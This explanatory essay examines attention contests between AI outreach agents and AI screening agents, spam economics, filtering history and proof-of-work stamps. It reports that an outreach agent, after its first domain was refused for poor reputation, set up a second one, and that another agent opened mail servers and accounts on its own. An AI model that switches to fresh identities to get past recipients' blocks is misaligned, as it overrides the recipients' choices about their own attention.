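# Attention contests between AI agents that send messages and AI agents that screen them

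## What an attention contest is

In an attention contest, senders compete for a recipient's limited attention and the recipient tries to ration it. Email has produced such contests for decades, and telephone calls, job applications and scientific submissions produce them too. Both sides have recently begun to delegate the work to AI systems. An outreach agent finds recipients, writes to them and follows up on behalf of a person or firm. A gatekeeping agent reads incoming messages for a recipient and decides what to show, answer or discard.

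Two such agents met around the middle of 2026 in the inbox of The Pragmatic Engineer, an engineering newsletter with about 450,000 subscribers. Easton's *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, a post written by the outreach agent itself, describes the exchange. The agent, ColonistOne, runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and does the marketing for The Colony, a social network whose users are AI agents. It sent the newsletter's author, Gergely Orosz, a tip about a way in which groups of AI agents go wrong. The next day the newsletter's "anti-AI bot" replied with the newsletter's policy: "if an AI wrote an email, expect AI to read it at most". The bot had judged the tip to be machine-written and close to slop, and would not forward it to a human. It had also blocked the sender's entire domain. ColonistOne then held back five more pitches it had ready to send from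 that domain.

This account comes only from the sender's side. ColonistOne concluded that the bot had recognised machine-written prose, but ColonistOne also says its email signature discloses that it is an AI, so the bot may simply have read the signature.

It is harder to tell whether the bot decided well. The tip was a first contact, a message from a sender who has no earlier relationship with the recipient, so the bot had no history to go on. If Orosz would have wanted to see the tip, blocking it was a false positive. Passing on a pitch that Orosz did not want would have been a false negative. No human at the newsletter read the tip, so probably nobody there knows whether blocking it was a mistake.

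### An open channel and cheap identities

ColonistOne needed nobody's permission to write to Orosz, as the designers of email intended. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) says that letting people write to each other without prior arrangement is a "core benefit" of email, because so much human communication is spontaneous. It also defines the users of email as "people, organizations, or processes", so the sender or the recipient can be a program. *RFC 5068* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2007), a document on good practice for mail operators, observes that the features that make email convenient (low cost, speed, near-universal reach, no need for an introduction) also made it well suited to unwanted mail. Much of that mail is spam, which means unsolicited bulk messages, whatever their content.

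A recipient who blocks a sender blocks only that sender's current address or domain (the part after the @ sign), and anyone can register a new domain for a few dollars. Gmail had refused mail from the agent ColonistOne's first domain, which was eight months old, because of its poor reputation, so ColonistOne had already set up a second.

The best figures on the cost of replaceable domain names come from research on phishing, which is fraud rather than marketing, though both kinds of sender buy from the same registrars. *INFERMAL* (2025) compared registration conditions with the number of malicious domains and found that each dollar off the fee was associated with 49% more of them. According to slides on the same research from RIPE 90, a meeting of network operators, the 49% applies to promotional discounts, while a dollar off the ordinary retail price was associated with only 6.6% more. Malicious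 domains cost $4.71 on average and benign ones $8.62. The strongest association was with automation. Abuse counts were 401% higher at registrars that let programs register domains or open accounts. These are correlations, and registrars that court bulk buyers may differ in other ways, but they fit the idea of cheap identities, meaning names or addresses that a blocked sender can replace at almost no cost.

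Vendors now sell the same convenience to AI agents. AgentMail, an email provider for agents, advertises inboxes that a program can create by itself, with charges based on use. A new name does start at a disadvantage because it has no record. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes an email from an agent that claimed to have set up its own mail server. The agent wrote that in twenty hours of trying to open accounts and earn money online, it had been stopped by puzzles meant to exclude bots, distrust of its network address, rules against new accounts and payment delays, but never by an identity check.

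### What agents are and why reading costs them money

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) roughly defines an agent as a language model that developers have joined to a loop in which it can observe its surroundings, plan, use tools, update a memory and check the results. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a general goal through at least three tool uses of its own choosing, change things beyond the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. An outreach agent can fit that description well. When told to find customers, it searches forums, reads company websites, finds an address and writes to it. Most of the 30 products do not disclose by default that they are AI.

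Gatekeeping agents are often simpler. Never Enough's *Humans can't sort email* describes one that its author built to read every incoming message and decide only whether he needs to see it. It archives about 80% of his mail. Such a tool might fail the index's test of generality, but it matters here because it decides what a person sees.

Reading costs money for both kinds of agent. Companies that run language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Customers pay for the tokens the model takes in and, at a higher rate, for those it produces, including any hidden reasoning before the answer. In Anthropic's *Pricing* for November 2026, a million input tokens cost $0.10 on the small model Haiku 5.5, $2 on the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 and $8 on the large Fable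 5.2, and output tokens cost five times as much. OpenAI's prices match, at $8 for the large GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its *Flagship models*, and $0.10 for the small GPT-6 Luna, according to its standard price list.

Suppose a gatekeeping agent reads 1,000 tokens per email, mostly its owner's instructions plus a 150-word message, and writes a 50-token verdict. Screening each email would cost about a hundredth of a cent on Haiku, a quarter of a cent on Sonnet and one cent on Fable.

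Besides money, reading is limited by how much text a model can hold at once, so each message it reads takes up room that something else could have used. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that messages are easy to deliver to an agent and that reading them is the scarce resource. Their simulations therefore give every agent a reading budget, a maximum number of messages it can read in a given period. People also have a limit on how much they can read, though it is usually not stated.

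### The congestion model

A small model shows how a reading budget and a low sending cost interact. A recipient reads B messages a day, picked at random from the N that arrive. A message that the recipient reads is worth g to its sender on average, and sending one costs c. When N is larger than B, each message has a chance of B/N of being read, so it earns its sender gB/N on average. As long as that exceeds c, somebody can profit by sending one more. Senders stop entering when the two are equal:

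N = gB/c

As an illustration, suppose B = 20 and g = $0.50. If sending a message costs $0.05, 200 messages arrive each day. If the cost falls to $0.005, 2,000 arrive.

If the recipient adds a gatekeeping agent that screens every message at a cost of k, the daily screening bill is kN. At k = $0.001, that is $0.20 for 200 messages and $2 for 2,000. Substituting the formula for N gives gB × (k/c), so the bill depends on the ratio of reading cost to sending cost. If cheaper tokens cut k and c by the same proportion, the number of messages grows but the bill stays the same. If only c falls, the recipient's bill rises.

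| | c = $0.05 | c = $0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 200 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the recipient reads a given message | 10% | 1% |
| Total spending by senders | $10 | $10 |
| Screening bill at k = $0.001 | $0.20 | $2 |

The third row shows that senders spend the same $10 a day in both cases, which is all they earn from twenty readings at $0.50 each. A single firm that controlled all the mail to this recipient would send only twenty messages, spend $1 at the higher sending cost and keep $9. Competing senders cannot hold back like that. Each message after the twentieth adds no readings and makes the other messages less likely to be read, but its sender considers only its own chance of being read.

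The sender also leaves the recipient's losses out of its calculation. Suppose the recipient would want ten of the day's messages and reads twenty at random. If 200 messages arrive each day, the recipient finds one wanted message a day on average, but if 2,000 arrive, only one every ten days. This is congestion, the loss that arises when so many messages arrive that each gets less attention. A gatekeeping agent can recover much of that loss, but then the recipient pays for the screening, and the sender doesn't take k into account either. Economists call a cost that one party's choice puts on others a negative externality, and CircleID's *Cybercriminals are driving significant domain name market demand* applies the term to the harm done through cheaply registered domains. The usual remedy is to charge a price, and Sreedhar and colleagues point to earlier research on postage, refundable deposits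 and tolls for joining a queue.

The model leaves out a lot. Real recipients do not read at random, senders differ in what they stand to gain, and many firms hold back out of decency or fear of the law. The model also treats all senders as strangers with equal claims to the recipient's attention. But it shows why a fall in sending costs may not make anyone better off, including senders.

### What delegation changes

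When agents do the work, every term in the model changes, beginning with c. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes two pitches that arrived after Jay commented on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Both agents had read the comment and Jay's company's website. One quoted a remark about customers who had switched from a rival product and asked why, in that case, the company was offering a 40% discount. Jay notes that a person would once have spent a few minutes on such a message, which limited how many anyone could send.

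In the model, five minutes of work at $24 an hour makes c equal to $2. With g at $0.50, nobody would send such a message even if the recipient read every one. An agent on Sonnet that makes two web searches, reads six average pages and writes 225 words costs about five cents at Anthropic's prices. If it already has its notes, the writing alone costs about half a cent. These are the two values of c in the table, so in theory carefully researched outreach goes from zero to hundreds or thousands of messages a day. The sender must also pay for domain names. A $4.71 domain that lasts for 1,000 messages before filters block it adds another half a cent to each message, and one that lasts for 100 adds almost five cents. Blocking therefore raises c only to the extent that a new name costs money.

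The gain per message read, g, can rise too. One of the agents that wrote to Jay was selling a research brief for $20. If one reader in forty bought it, each message read would bring in $0.50 before the cost of doing the work. Better targeting that doubled the share of buyers would double g, and with it the number of messages that arrive. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes receiving a similar pitch from an agent on iLands, the same platform for working agents, and finding it harder to dismiss than ordinary spam. A recipient can reject an irrelevant pitch in a second, but has to weigh a plausible criticism of their own project and cannot do that for everyone who sends one. So better messages may increase both the sender's gain and the human effort of reading.

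A recipient who delegates screening to an agent spends tokens instead of minutes of human attention, which greatly reduces k, by an amount that depends on the model. On the assumptions above, screening 2,000 messages a day costs about 25 cents with Haiku and $20 with Fable. If the agent also checks a sender's claims on the web, each search costs one cent, the same as it cost the sender.

Using a cheaper model to read messages is risky because cheap models can become less accurate when there are more messages to read. When Sreedhar and colleagues added 32 messages to an agent's input, the accuracy of a small OpenAI model fell from 93% to 77%. Larger models showed no comparable loss.

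The filter's two error rates complete the list, and they do different kinds of damage. The false negative rate determines whether sending unwanted mail is profitable. If a filter lets through a share f of unwanted messages and the recipient reads whatever gets through, each message sent earns f × g, so sending is unprofitable only when f is below c/g. With the numbers used above, the filter must pass fewer than 10% of unwanted messages to discourage senders who pay five cents per message, and fewer than 1% to discourage those who pay half a cent. A filter that passes more than this still saves its owner a lot of reading, but senders still have a reason to send. When sending gets cheaper, the recipient therefore needs a better filter to discourage senders, in addition to facing a larger bill.

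False positives harm both recipients and honest senders, and they are harder to notice because people seldom learn of messages they never see. In one of the simulations by Sreedhar and colleagues, agents looked for others who shared an interest while a language model sorted each recipient's mail into folders and ignored what it classified as junk. Under heavy unwanted traffic, agents using direct requests found only 21% to 26% of the matches possible with unlimited attention. Removing the unwanted traffic did not solve the problem, because the model often classified genuine requests as junk. A stricter filter catches more unwanted mail but usually blocks more wanted mail too. Senders making a good first contact have the most to lose, because they have no history to offset a wrong guess by the filter.

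## Spammers against filters, 1994 to 2012

In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards older than the web. Readers were furious, but the lawyers said they had found plenty of clients. Bulk emailers soon took the same approach. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares bulk email with advertising by post. At the low end of its estimates, mailing a million letters cost $250,000 and drew about 21,500 responses, or roughly $12 per response. An email cost almost nothing to send, so a campaign could make a profit even if nearly everybody ignored it, and spammers could earn more by sending more.

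Recipients could do little to raise the cost of sending, so for most of the next two decades they tried to reduce the share of unwanted messages that got past their filters.

### Moves and countermoves

The first filters were lists of words. Administrators wrote rules such as "discard anything that mentions Viagra", and spammers responded with misspellings, stray punctuation and pictures of text. Every new spelling needed a new rule, and the rules also blocked legitimate messages that used the listed words, such as those from pharmacists.

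Blocklists screened messages by where they came from rather than by their wording. Volunteers and companies published lists of network addresses that had sent spam, and mail servers refused connections from those addresses. Spammers then began to send through other people's machines, at first using servers whose owners had carelessly let anyone relay mail. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes how blocklists and a campaign to close those servers pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

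A botnet gives spammers many cheap identities to send from. In the spring of 2008, Kanich and colleagues compared the machines in the Storm botnet with a widely used blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those had already been listed, typically for several days, when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. The rest were added after a median of an hour and a half. A blocklist probably can't do much better than that, but Storm kept sending spam. Many mail servers did not act on the list, and others stopped only part of the traffic.

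Another defence relied on spam being sent in bulk. A program reduced each message to a short code, called a fingerprint, and mail servers shared their codes. If the same code turned up at thousands of unconnected addresses, the message was almost certainly a mass mailing. Popular newsletters produced the same pattern, so these systems needed lists of exceptions. Spammers responded by making every copy different. Storm's operators sent templates and word lists to infected machines, which used them to compose a unique message for each address.

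By then it made sense to let a program learn what spam looked like. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word has appeared in a user's spam and in the user's wanted mail, and combines the counts by the rules of probability. The usual version, naive Bayes, treats the words as independent of each other, which is false but makes the arithmetic easy:

odds of spam = (odds before reading) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

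A word's ratio is its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in wanted mail. Suppose half of a user's mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. "Prescription" has appeared in 10% of the spam and 1% of the wanted mail, a ratio of 10. "Discount" has appeared in 12% of the spam and 3% of the wanted mail, a ratio of 4. A message with both words has odds of 1 × 10 × 4, or 40 to 1, which is a probability of about 98% that it is spam.

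Whether 98% is enough to block the message depends on how bad a false positive is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives its filter one point for each correct decision and deducts one point for each spam message it lets through. It deducts 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a wanted message. With the mildest penalty, blocking a message scores two points more than delivering it if it is spam and eleven points less if it is not, so the filter should block only when the odds that it is spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5. The harsher penalties raise that threshold to 50.5 and 500.5. The message with odds of 40 is therefore blocked only under the mildest penalty.

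Senders could defeat this method by adding words common in the user's wanted mail. If "seminar" has appeared in 0.5% of the user's spam and 5% of the wanted mail, its ratio is 0.1, and adding it to the advertisement lowers the odds from 40 to 4, below even the lowest threshold. But the sender had to guess which words to add, and these differ between a linguist and a plumber, so people who trained a filter on their own mail had some protection.

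Large webmail providers could learn from the mail of many users instead of one. They put a button beside each message for reporting spam and pooled the clicks, so that reports from a few users could protect millions of others within minutes. They could combine those reports with blocklists, fingerprints and word statistics, and change the mixture without telling anybody. Spammers responded by attacking the shared data and by opening accounts at the same providers, whose servers others could not block without losing legitimate mail. When Levchenko and colleagues collected web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, they found 17.8 million distinct domains. A botnet called Rustock accounted for 13.6 million of them, nearly all meaningless, which its operators were using to fill blocklists with junk.

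### Asking strangers to confirm

A challenge-response system holds the first message from any new sender and automatically writes back, asking the sender to click on a link or copy out some distorted letters. If the sender does so, the system delivers the message and lets that sender through from then on. It does not try to judge the message itself. EarthLink, a large American internet provider, offered such a system to its customers in 2003. The task takes about ten seconds, which is easy for someone with a reason to write but impossible to repeat for ten million recipients.

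Challenge-response systems often sent their challenges to people who had written to nobody, because spammers forged return addresses and email had no general way to check them before domain authentication spread. A popular system could therefore become a large source of unsolicited mail. These systems also held up receipts, tickets and password reminders, because the programs that send them do not read replies. If both correspondents used such a system, each system could hold the other's challenge. Many people who received a challenge didn't bother to answer it, particularly if they had written to do the recipient a favour.

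Solving a puzzle also became weaker evidence that a sender was not a spammer. *The Economics of Spam*, a working paper by Reiley and Rao (2012), mentions an international labour market for breaking computer security, which included people who solved distorted-letter puzzles for a small fee. A challenge then cost a spammer a little money, while an honest stranger needed time and patience to solve it. Once ordinary filters had become good, few users had reason to impose challenges on everyone who wrote to them. Proof of work was also meant to impose a burden on strangers, but it puts the work on the sender's computer instead of the sender.

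### Filtering as a game

Filter designers spent these years reacting to spammers' latest tactics. Dalvi and colleagues asked whether a filter could predict the next one, and modelled the contest as a game.

The filter begins with a naive Bayes rule learned from undisguised mail, and the sender knows the rule. Each change to a message, such as an added word or a synonym, has a cost, and each spam message that gets through has a value. For every message that the filter would block, the sender finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the odds that it is spam below the threshold. The sender makes those changes only if they cost less than a delivery is worth, since a spammer gains nothing from a disguise so heavy that the advertisement no longer sells.

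Now the filter moves again. For each innocent-looking message x′, it works out which spam messages a sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the sender would send as x′

In the earlier example, only one spam message in 200 naturally contains "seminar". But if adding "seminar" is the easiest way to disguise the drug advertisement, every copy of that advertisement will contain the word. The odds that the message is spam are then 800 to 1, which is 200 times the 4 to 1 that the word counts suggest. The danger of this method is that an honest invitation to a pharmacology seminar with a discounted fee would get the same score.

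Dalvi and colleagues tested it on two collections of real email. One came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 2,412 wanted messages and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one unit for each word added or replaced. In another version, it lost units for each added character, which allowed about 200 added characters per message. With the mildest penalty for false positives, the two filters let through the following numbers of the 481 spam messages.

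| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The other filter recovered nearly all of that loss, but it did less well when spammers replaced words with synonyms, which leaves fewer traces.

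Although the filter was more suspicious, it blocked less wanted mail than the ordinary filter in this test. It blocked none when the spammer added words, while the ordinary filter blocked two messages. This happened because a spammer who can easily disguise a message will rarely send it undisguised, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be something else, such as a colleague writing about a sale.

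The contest never reached an equilibrium when the researchers ran it for many rounds. In the version with added words, the spammer adds words that the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. After those words appear in spam, the filter stops treating them that way, so the spammer drops them. Once they are absent from spam, they count as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to using them. The filter's score swung between two values. Throughout, the filter designed to anticipate disguise did much better than the one that was not. If real contests resemble this one, recipients should expect to keep updating their filters indefinitely.

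The assumptions are strong. Each player knows the other's costs and gains, the spammer knows the filter's exact word counts, and nobody has tampered with the mail used to train the filter initially. Rustock's operators later did something very like that tampering. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the spammer's perfect knowledge unrealistic, but they also give efficient methods for an outsider to learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it, and show on real spam data that these methods work.

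A more important limitation for studying attention contests is that the model takes the amount of spam as given. The spammer chooses how to disguise a message but not whether to send it, so the model cannot show whether better filters lead to less spam. Answering that question required finding out how much spam earned.

### One sale in twelve million messages

Spammers do not publish accounts, so before 2008 the figures for their revenue were mostly guesses. An IBM researcher said that spam from the Storm botnet was bringing in "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues found a way to measure spam revenue without sending any spam of their own.

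Storm had three layers. A few master servers issued orders, infected machines called workers sent the mail, and other infected machines called proxies relayed messages between the two. The researchers ran eight proxies on computers under their control. When orders for a campaign passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to websites they had built. One was a near-perfect copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. It let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error when they tried to pay. Another imitated a site that tricked people into installing Storm's software, but supplied a harmless program instead. The people on Storm's lists would have received the spam anyway, and the new links took those who clicked to harmless sites.

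The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days and covered 347.6 million messages. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly 24% of them. The messages produced 10,522 visits to the website and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. All but one were for "male enhancement" products. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

That is small, but the researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day over the whole period, or $9,500 a day counting only active days. If Storm had sent this spam all year without a break, it would have brought in about $3.5 million, split perhaps evenly between the spammer and the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are shaky because they rest on 28 people in one campaign who tried to buy and might have changed their minds.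 They warn other researchers against using their conversion rate elsewhere.

The sample brought in about $7.90 per million messages, or just under $4 after the pharmacy took its half. Spammers who rented a botnet reportedly paid close to $80 per million, so the rental price would have had to fall by a factor of 20 for the campaign to break even. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since it used the same address lists as the campaign that spread their software. Filters had, in effect, driven out anyone who had to pay the market price to advertise these pills, and left the business to people who owned botnets.

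Four dollars per million messages is about 0.0004 cents per message. An outreach agent that spends half a cent writing each message must earn more than a thousand times that amount per message to break even, so it cannot cover its costs by selling to the kind of customer who sustained Storm.

The software campaigns help to explain why blocking machines did not stop the botnet. The main one sent messages to about 84 million addresses, and 316 people ran the fake program, a success rate almost fifty times that of the pharmacy campaign. People were much more willing to open a free electronic postcard than to pay for pills. Scaled up, that rate implies that Storm gained between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day while such campaigns were running. Each machine gave the operators a new address to send from, and they recruited it with the same spam engine that they used for everything else.

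The researchers also had Storm send its spam to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail and about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, set slightly more leniently than usual, let through one in 760. If every recipient's filter had worked as well as Gmail's, fewer than 24,000 of the campaign's messages would have reached inboxes, and nearly half of those would have had to produce a visit to account for the 10,522 visits the researchers counted. Most visitors therefore probably had weaker filters or looked in their junk folders.

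Storm also sent mail to many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence, few of which received much spam each. The United States received the most spam but had the lowest response rate, while India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. Because most countries responded in similar proportions to the pills and to the postcards, Kanich and colleagues attributed these differences mainly to the quality of filtering and to what users had learned about spam. A spammer could thus make a living from the worst-protected recipients while failing almost completely with everyone else, because it cost next to nothing to send mail to them all.

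### Following the money

About a tenth of the visits to the fake pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email. A spam campaign therefore needed a website that stayed up for weeks to collect all of its revenue, and it also needed suppliers and a way to take payment. Levchenko and colleagues set out to map these dependencies, any of which might be easier to attack than the email.

Researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses that spammers had advertised between August and October 2010, using seven outside collections and botnet software they ran themselves. Their crawlers visited sites on domains that covered 98% of those addresses, and the researchers then grouped the pages by similarity. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and found only 45 programmes or brands behind 69,002 domains in these trades. Most were affiliate programmes,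 businesses that supply the shop, take the payment, post the goods and pay the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50%.

The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, and a bank authorised 76 of them. Of the 56 payments that went through in full, 49 led to a delivery. The steps behind one order were spread across six countries. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. The computer that translated the domain name was in China, the shop's web server was in Brazil and the payment page was hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later a parcel arrived from Chennai in India.

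Banks were the scarce part of the operation. Thirteen handled the 76 authorised orders, and three handled payments for more than 95% of the spam in the study. The Azerbaijani bank alone accounted for over 60%. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian registrar behind almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily switch registrars. They could buy a new domain for under a dollar from any of about 900 registrars and rent a new server for $30 a month. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks of paperwork, and few banks would knowingly accept a spammer as a customer.

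Levchenko and colleagues concluded that pressure on banks would do more harm to spammers than taking down domains or servers. The evidence for the bottleneck is good, although the 95% is a share of spam sent and is a poor guide to sales. They also assumed that every shop in an affiliate programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions. It is less certain how firmly the bottleneck would hold, because four months later some programmes still used the same bank but many had switched, even though no one had organised a campaign against them.

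The finding also depends on what the spammers were selling. Banks were reluctant to serve these shops because they sold counterfeits and unlicensed medicines. A firm that sends a million unwanted emails about legitimate accounting software has no trouble finding a bank. Most senders who now use outreach agents are not criminals, so the payment system is not a weak point for them as it was for the spammers.

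### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, and the worldwide revenue of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million, a ratio of about 100 to 1. In their working paper, they compared this ratio with those for other activities that harm third parties. It was at least 100 times the ratio for car pollution and three times the ratio for car theft.

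The revenue estimate builds on work like that of Kanich and colleagues, in which computer scientists infiltrated spammers' operations. *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, a response on the economics blog Digitopoly, describes the two main parts of the cost estimate. The larger is the time users spend on spam that gets past their filters. Rao and Reiley allowed five seconds for each message and valued time at $25 an hour, or about three and a half cents a message. The total was $14 billion a year, equivalent to roughly a billion messages a day. The other part, about $6.5 billion, is what firms spend on servers and anti-spam technology. Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012) quotes a passage from Rao and Reiley's article, according to which spam forced firms to maintain more than five times the server capacity they would otherwise have needed.

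Digitopoly objects that dealing with a spam message takes more like one second than five, which reduces the $14 billion to $2.8 billion and the total to a little over $9 billion. The technology figure is also uncertain, and part of it is profit for security firms, which is a transfer rather than a loss to society. The post gives the spammers' revenue as $300 million instead of $200 million. If all of that is right, the ratio falls to around 30 to 1. This is a large correction, but the argument still holds because spam would still cost others about thirty times what it earns. However, Rao and Reiley compare American costs with worldwide revenue, so counting worldwide costs would raise the ratio.

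Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) raise the deeper objection that some people want spam. They leave aside fraud and malicious software, and treat the rest as ordinary advertising. They argue that if people buy from it, it must be worth something to them, by the economic principle of revealed preference (that choices show what people value). An earlier version of the paper, *Using Uncensored Communication Channels to Divert Spam Traffic* (Chiao and MacKie-Mason, 2006), proposes an open channel without filters, where advertisers could reach people who wanted to hear from them and would have less reason to bother others.

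They are right that buyers' benefits belong in the sum, but those benefits probably do not change it much. If everyone who bought from spam had been willing to pay twice the price, the buyers' gain would equal the $200 million they spent, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 50. The gain would have to be about a hundred times what they spent to cancel the cost entirely. Reiley and Rao add that most advertising gives its audience something in return, such as a television programme, and spam does not. It is also unclear why a spammer would stay in the open channel when reaching everyone else is almost free.

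Neither side of this argument has a good number for false positives. Rao and Reiley, in the passage that Hern quotes, list important messages lost in the junk folder among the harms of spam. But the two cost figures in Digitopoly's breakdown leave out those losses, covering only the time spent handling spam that got through and the technology that stopped the rest. The omission could be serious if one wanted message in a thousand disappears and some of those are job offers.

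### What filtering achieved

By 2012 filters had kept email usable for ordinary people. Rao and Reiley estimate that without firms' spending on anti-spam technology, users would have received 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They don't mean the trillion literally, because people would have given up on email long before. Digitopoly concludes from this that the $8 billion to $20 billion a year that spam costs is the price of letting strangers write to each other, and that users might reasonably prefer a cheaper system limited to a closed circle of contacts.

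Spammers kept sending despite filters. Kanich and colleagues cite an industry estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008, and argue that content filters had forced spammers to send more. If a filter lets through half as many messages, a spammer who wants the same number of readers has to send twice as many, and with a botnet the extra copies cost almost nothing. In terms of the congestion model, filters greatly reduced the share of messages that got through, but botnets also greatly reduced the cost of sending them.

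Filtering also changed who ran email. A provider with a hundred million accounts sees a new campaign within minutes, collects thousands of reports about it and spreads the cost of its engineers over all of its users. A small company with its own mail server sees only a few copies and has to buy protection from someone else. Reiley and Rao give these economies of scale as one reason why a few large firms came to provide so much of the world's email, and Digitopoly names Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as the winners. Users who left a badly protected server for one of the three then reported spam there, which further improved its filter. Anyone could still send an email to anyone without asking permission, but whether a stranger's message reached the inbox increasingly depended on unpublished rules at three American companies, which gave them political as well as technical power.

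## Charging senders in computation, 1992 to 2007

Filters left the cost of sending a message close to zero. In 1992, before most people had email, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed raising it by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message and attach the answer. Such an answer is a proof of work, which is easily checked evidence that a sender used computation on a message. The scheme requires no payment. Someone who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but someone who sends millions would run out of computing time.

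Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, restated the idea as a requirement that only strangers would have to meet, which was to spend about ten seconds of computing "just for me and just for this message". At that rate, one machine can send a little over 8,000 messages a day. Spammers were then sending two to three billion a day, so they would have needed 250,000 to 375,000 machines to maintain that volume.

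### How a stamp works

The scheme needs a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check. One of Dwork and Naor's original examples was finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 23, then 8 is a square root of 18, because 8 squared is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, but finding it takes several. With a 300-digit prime, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it still takes one.

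Adam Back, a cryptographer who did not know of their work, came up with a simpler version in 1997 and called it Hashcash. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes an improved form. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of bits of fixed length. The output looks random, changes completely if one character of the text changes, and gives no clue to what text would produce a desired result. To make a stamp, the sender's program does the following:

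1. It writes a short line containing the recipient's address, the date, some random characters and a counter.
2. It hashes the line.
3. If the output begins with 20 zeros, the line is a valid stamp, and the program puts it in the email's header. If not, the program adds one to the counter and hashes the line again.

Each attempt has one chance in 2²⁰ of success, so a stamp takes about a million attempts on average, or roughly a second on a computer of the time. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error. To check the stamp, the recipient's program hashes the finished line once and counts the zeros. Requiring one more zero doubles the sender's average work without adding to the recipient's. By chance, about 5% of stamps take more than three times the average number of attempts.

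Because the hashed text includes the recipient's address, a stamp made for Alice isn't valid for Bob, and a spammer with a million recipients must make a million stamps. Alice's program also keeps a list of the stamps it has received, so nobody can use one twice. The date keeps this list from growing forever, since her program can reject old stamps and delete them from the list. A patient attacker could still spend a year making stamps with the same future date, then send them all at once. To prevent this, Back proposed including something unpredictable in every stamp, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

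### Unequal machines

A puzzle that takes a new computer a few seconds may take an old one a minute, and spammers can buy new computers. In *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2005) measured this difference in speed on five machines bought between 2000 and 2002, and compared Hashcash with a puzzle of their own.

| Machine and approximate price | 100 Hashcash stamps | 128 memory-bound puzzles |
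|---|---|---|
| Server, $3,000 | 110 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Desktop, $600 | 140 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Laptop, $1,000 | 330 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Set-top box, $300 | 1,430 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Handheld, $500 | 1,920 seconds | 100 seconds |

The handheld took 17.5 times as long as the server on Hashcash, but only 4.5 times as long as the desktop on the memory-bound puzzle. The gap was smaller on the second puzzle because memory varies much less in speed than processors do. A memory-bound puzzle makes the computer spend most of its time fetching numbers from scattered places in memory, and a fast processor has to wait for them just as a slow one does.

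In the design by Abadi and colleagues, the recipient picks a secret number and applies a simple scrambling function to it about 2,000 times. The sender receives the final result and has to work back to the secret number. The quickest way to undo a step is to look it up in a table of four million entries, which is too big for the processor's cache. Several inputs can give the same output, so the sender has to search many possible paths and needs about a million lookups on average to find the secret number. Doubling the number of steps doubles the recipient's work and quadruples the sender's.

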